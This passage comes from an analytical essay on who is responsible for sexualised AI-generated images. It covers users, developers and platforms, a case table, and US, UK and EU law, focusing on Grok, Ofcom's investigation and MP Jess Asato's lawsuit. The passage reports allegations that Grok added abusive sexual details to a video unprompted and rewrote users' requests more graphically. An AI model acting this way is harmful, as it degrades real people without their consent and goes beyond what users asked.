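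Grok's developer and X, the platform, belong to the same corporate group, so they can't easily blame each other. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued both X and its parent company, SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026) reports that the states allege weak safeguards, misleading claims and profits from content made without consent.

### Everyone shapes what the others do

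Wagner and Cetinic describe a cycle in which popular pictures influence new models, which then influence the next pictures. Asadchy and Schich, who studied the Discord prompts, also draw attention to the interfaces that people use to write them. On this view, users, developers and platforms share responsibility because they all respond to one another.

If users, developers and platforms share responsibility, each may use that as an excuse to wait for the others to act. It would also be unfair to treat a company that trained a model and a person who copied a popular prompt as equally responsible.

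Responsibility can be shared even when the shares are unequal or can't be calculated. There is often no single correct way to divide a result between the prompts and the model. Courts face a similar problem when two people together cause one injury. In many legal systems, they can order either person to pay the full damages and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves.

Prevention doesn't require working out each party's share of responsibility, because each can be responsible for what it controls. Users control their requests and what they post, developers control defaults and refusals, and platforms control ranking, payments and removal. This seems the most useful version of the view that responsibility is shared, since it gives each party something specific to do.

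### The freedom to make sexual fiction

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that the picture is harmful. When an adult asks for a sexual picture of an invented adult, critics have to show that the picture is harmful.

The case for allowing such pictures is that the people in them don't exist, so nobody's consent is missing. Many countries already let adults write, draw and film sexual fiction. A picture the user keeps private also can't offend anyone else. People who would ban it therefore need to identify a harm, not just their own distaste.

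A picture of an "invented" woman could harm a real woman who looks like her, whether the likeness is accidental or the user lied about inventing her. This is a good reason to check for likenesses and respond to complaints, but not to ban pictures that resemble nobody in particular.

When developers train a model on users' preferences, one person's tastes can also affect other people's pictures. Developers can avoid this without restricting what anyone makes, by leaving sexual pictures out of their preference data or keeping each user's preferences separate.

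The hardest objection to answer is that millions of pictures presenting women mainly as bodies could change how people see women, even if no single picture does measurable harm. Experiments on objectification make this plausible, although they don't show how much AI-generated pictures add to the effect of advertising, film and pornography. Since the effect would depend on people seeing the pictures, it is a stronger argument for limiting public display and promotion than for banning private use. A platform could hide sexual pictures by default and still let adults make them.

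This freedom doesn't oblige any company to make the pictures, just as a publisher doesn't have to accept an erotic novel. It becomes harder to exercise if a few companies effectively decide for everyone, as payment processors did for several sites in 2025. The argument applies only to pictures of adults, and many countries prohibit sexual pictures of children even when the children are invented.

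Laws against abuse can also be too broad. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun such apps and their users, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and fairly clearly unconstitutional.

### Four cases

The table applies the questions about cause, blame and prevention to four cases. Liability depends on the country.

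| Case | Main causes | Who is to blame | Who can best prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral prompt returns a sexualised woman | Training data, tuning and other model defaults | The developer, if it knew or should have checked | The developer |
| A user explicitly requests a fictional adult | The user's request | Nobody, if the freedom argument succeeds | The platform, by limiting unwanted exposure |
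| A user sexualises a real woman's photo | The request and a tool that accepts it | The user, and a developer that ignored an obvious use | The developer of a hosted service, by refusing |
| One person makes an adapter of a real woman and another uses it for an intimate picture | Both people's choices, the base model and the host | The person who makes the picture, and the adapter's maker if they intended or expected this | The hosting site, before people download the adapter |

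When a neutral prompt produces a sexualised image, the user isn't responsible for the sexual content, because they didn't request it. How much the developer is to blame depends on how often this happens. One sexualised picture in ten thousand may be unavoidable, but a developer could measure and reduce a rate that is several times higher for women than for men. Earlier users may have contributed by preferring revealing pictures, but unlike the developer, they probably didn't know that their clicks would affect other people's results.

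A user who didn't ask for sexualised content can still become responsible by choosing to share it. Someone who asks for an image of a lawyer 50 times and posts only the most sexualised result has chosen what others see. With the photo editor Lensa, a real person was sexualised without consent, though no user had asked for that.

The user is most clearly to blame when they make a sexualised edit of a stranger's photo. But the developer of a hosted service is better placed to prevent it, because one effective refusal rule works against every user, while police have to find offenders one at a time. Such a rule doesn't help when someone edits the photo with an open model at home, and legal deterrence may then be the main protection left.

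A rule that treats users and developers as separate groups will be hard to apply to adapters, because someone who trains an adapter is a user of the base model and a developer of the adapter. Suppose a fan trains an adapter on a singer's concert photos to make posters, and a stranger uses it to make an intimate picture. The stranger is to blame for the picture, but the fan isn't, unless they had reason to expect that use, as they would if they had advertised the adapter as "sexy".

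### What US law covers

The main US federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It criminalises knowingly publishing an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-generated one. For a fake picture of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Threatening to publish such a picture to intimidate, coerce or distress someone is also a crime.

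The Act doesn't make it a crime to create an intimate picture of an adult and keep it private. It defines a "digital forgery" as a picture that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one, which leaves out obvious fakes. It isn't clear whether a realistic picture counts if the thread around it shows that Grok made it.

The Act also takes its definition of "intimate" from an earlier statute that covers nudity and sexual acts. Many of the bikini edits on X would therefore probably fall outside that definition, although researchers counted them as sexualised.

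Platforms covered by the Act have a separate duty to let the person depicted request removal, and to remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that the criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had another year to comply, and the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, began enforcing their duty on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026).

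The FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer tools for undressing people in photos. It says such companies could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. According to the FTC's letter template, the warning is not a formal finding that the recipient broke the law.

These letters show that the agency considers some image tools platforms. The Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and services that publish or make available non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. X clearly provides a forum, but a general-purpose chatbot that returns pictures privately is harder to classify. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* guide says it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service".

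The removal duty can limit how far a picture spreads, but it starts only after someone has published the picture and the person in it has complained. Because the duty applies to pictures, it doesn't seem to require a site to remove an adapter that can produce them.

Other American cases could establish whether the developer is liable for making the pictures. Baltimore sued xAI in March under the city's consumer protection law. Women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations have also brought a proposed class action. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause that case or move it to Texas. The ruling doesn't settle who is liable.

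### Offences and platform duties in the UK

British law reaches further back towards the making of the picture. Computer Weekly describes three sets of offences:

- The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share or threaten to share an intimate image without consent, including a deepfake.
- Since February 2026, creating or requesting an explicit deepfake of an adult has also been an offence, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.
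- The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to supply AI tools specifically designed to create fake sexualised images.

The creation offence also covers pictures that are kept private, which the US Act does not. In June, a court convicted someone of this offence for the first time. He had uploaded photos of women and a child to an AI service to put them into sexual scenes.

The offence of supplying a tool covers some developers, but only those whose tools are "specifically designed" for the prohibited use. An app advertised for undressing people should be covered. A general image editor such as Grok probably isn't, and neither is an adapter that reproduces a singer's face, since it could equally be used to make a poster. In October, Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reported that the laws on deepfakes and nudification tools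 needed further implementation.

The Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering intimate image abuse. Platforms must also remove it swiftly once they know about it. Unlike the American removal rule, these duties apply before a victim complains. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

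### Where Ofcom's Grok investigation stands

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions on Grok but said the investigation would continue. It was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, and Ofcom hadn't issued a provisional decision that X broke the law. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds for one, X can respond before the final decision.

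The October update also narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography in certain circumstances, a flaw that wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful but legal content, without making any findings on them.

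If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, if X continues not to comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block the site. Ofcom planned to publish another update before the end of 2026.

Ofcom's investigation covers X, the platform, but not xAI, the developer of Grok. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction* reports that Ofcom decided on 3 February that it could not include xAI in the investigation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with one another, provide search or produce pornographic material. The same picture can therefore fall under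 different rules depending on whether Grok posts it publicly or returns it in a private chat.

### Jess Asato's case against xAI

Audibert pointed out that the Online Safety Act doesn't let victims sue. Asato's claim, filed at the High Court on 3 June 2026, therefore relies on data protection law and on misuse of private information, a civil wrong that English courts use to protect privacy. In *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the dispute as one about authorship, since the court may have to decide whether the user or the company made the picture.

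Asato criticised Grok publicly in January, and within days users were asking it for sexualised pictures of her. One result was a video, based on a television interview, that implied a sexual assault. In her written case, as summarised in JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), she argues that xAI is the "controller" of her data, meaning the party that decides why and how to use it, because xAI designed, trained and instructed Grok and published the results.

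Much of the case concerns Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. Asato's lawyers allege that these instructions included "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and "assume good intent". They also allege that Grok added abusive details to the video without any user asking for them.

She wants damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and an order to delete every copy of the images. The order would also require "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making pictures of her or training on her data.

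xAI, by then renamed SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the main arguments. The company says it has removed the pictures that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that reasonable people would recognise the remaining pictures as fictitious and implausible, so Asato can't reasonably expect privacy in them. It also denies breaching her data protection rights, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", and says she isn't entitled to the order.

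Asato answers that the company can't claim to be a neutral bystander. She says it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, collected images from the internet and published the results from its own account.

The privacy argument depends on whether privacy protects more than true facts, because an obvious fake reveals none. Audibert argues that a picture made to look exactly like someone, in order to degrade or harm her, misuses her private information. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a Court of Appeal judge said that the question is whether information is private, not whether it is true. That helps Asato, but the case was about a book, not pictures that everyone knows are fake. A fake can humiliate someone without deceiving anyone, so the company's argument addresses only part of the harm.

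The argument about prompts depends more on evidence. The company can at least say that it didn't choose the sexual details if the user typed all of them, but that defence is much weaker if Grok added some when it rewrote the request. Records of the original and rewritten requests would show which happened. Outside researchers can't see those records, but a court may be able to obtain them.

The company might still be a controller even if it didn't choose the details, because it decided how the system would process a photo and what it would refuse. The court hasn't ruled on any of this. If Asato wins, developers will have to consider the privacy of people who never used their product. If she loses because the pictures were obviously fake, people depicted in more realistic ones could still have a claim.

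### What EU law covers

The European Union has separate laws for platforms and AI systems. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and threats to fundamental rights. Computer Weekly reports that the European Commission opened an investigation into X and Grok under that law in January. In March, according to JURIST, an Amsterdam court issued a ban against xAI that applies in the Netherlands.

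Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes in a professional capacity to disclose that they are artificial. These labels can prevent deception, but they don't address whether the person depicted consented. In 2026, EU lawmakers negotiated an amendment to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images.

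### Little law on stereotyped defaults

Most of these rules protect real people or apply to content that is already illegal. If a model draws nearly all engineers as men, or gives invented women more revealing clothes than invented men, that usually breaks none of these rules. No identifiable person could ask for the picture to be removed, and the platform often has nothing illegal to remove.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering such defaults, because the systemic risks it lists include effects on the right to non-discrimination. A very large platform with its own image generator might have to assess whether the generator's defaults harm women as a group. But the duty is general and doesn't set a permitted share of women or a maximum rate of sexualised pictures. It also wouldn't apply to a small company's model or to one that someone runs at home.

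The AI Act's rules on bias in training data apply to systems classed as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants. Image generators don't usually fall into that class.

Some rules apply to how people use a picture. The UK's advertising code, for instance, prohibits gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. Advertisers must follow it whether they use a photograph or an image from any AI model. Data protection law might also help customers if a service sexualises their own portraits, since the service is processing a real person's data.

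Developers mostly set their own standards for images of invented people outside advertising. They therefore have little legal reason to measure their models' defaults, although they are best able to change them.
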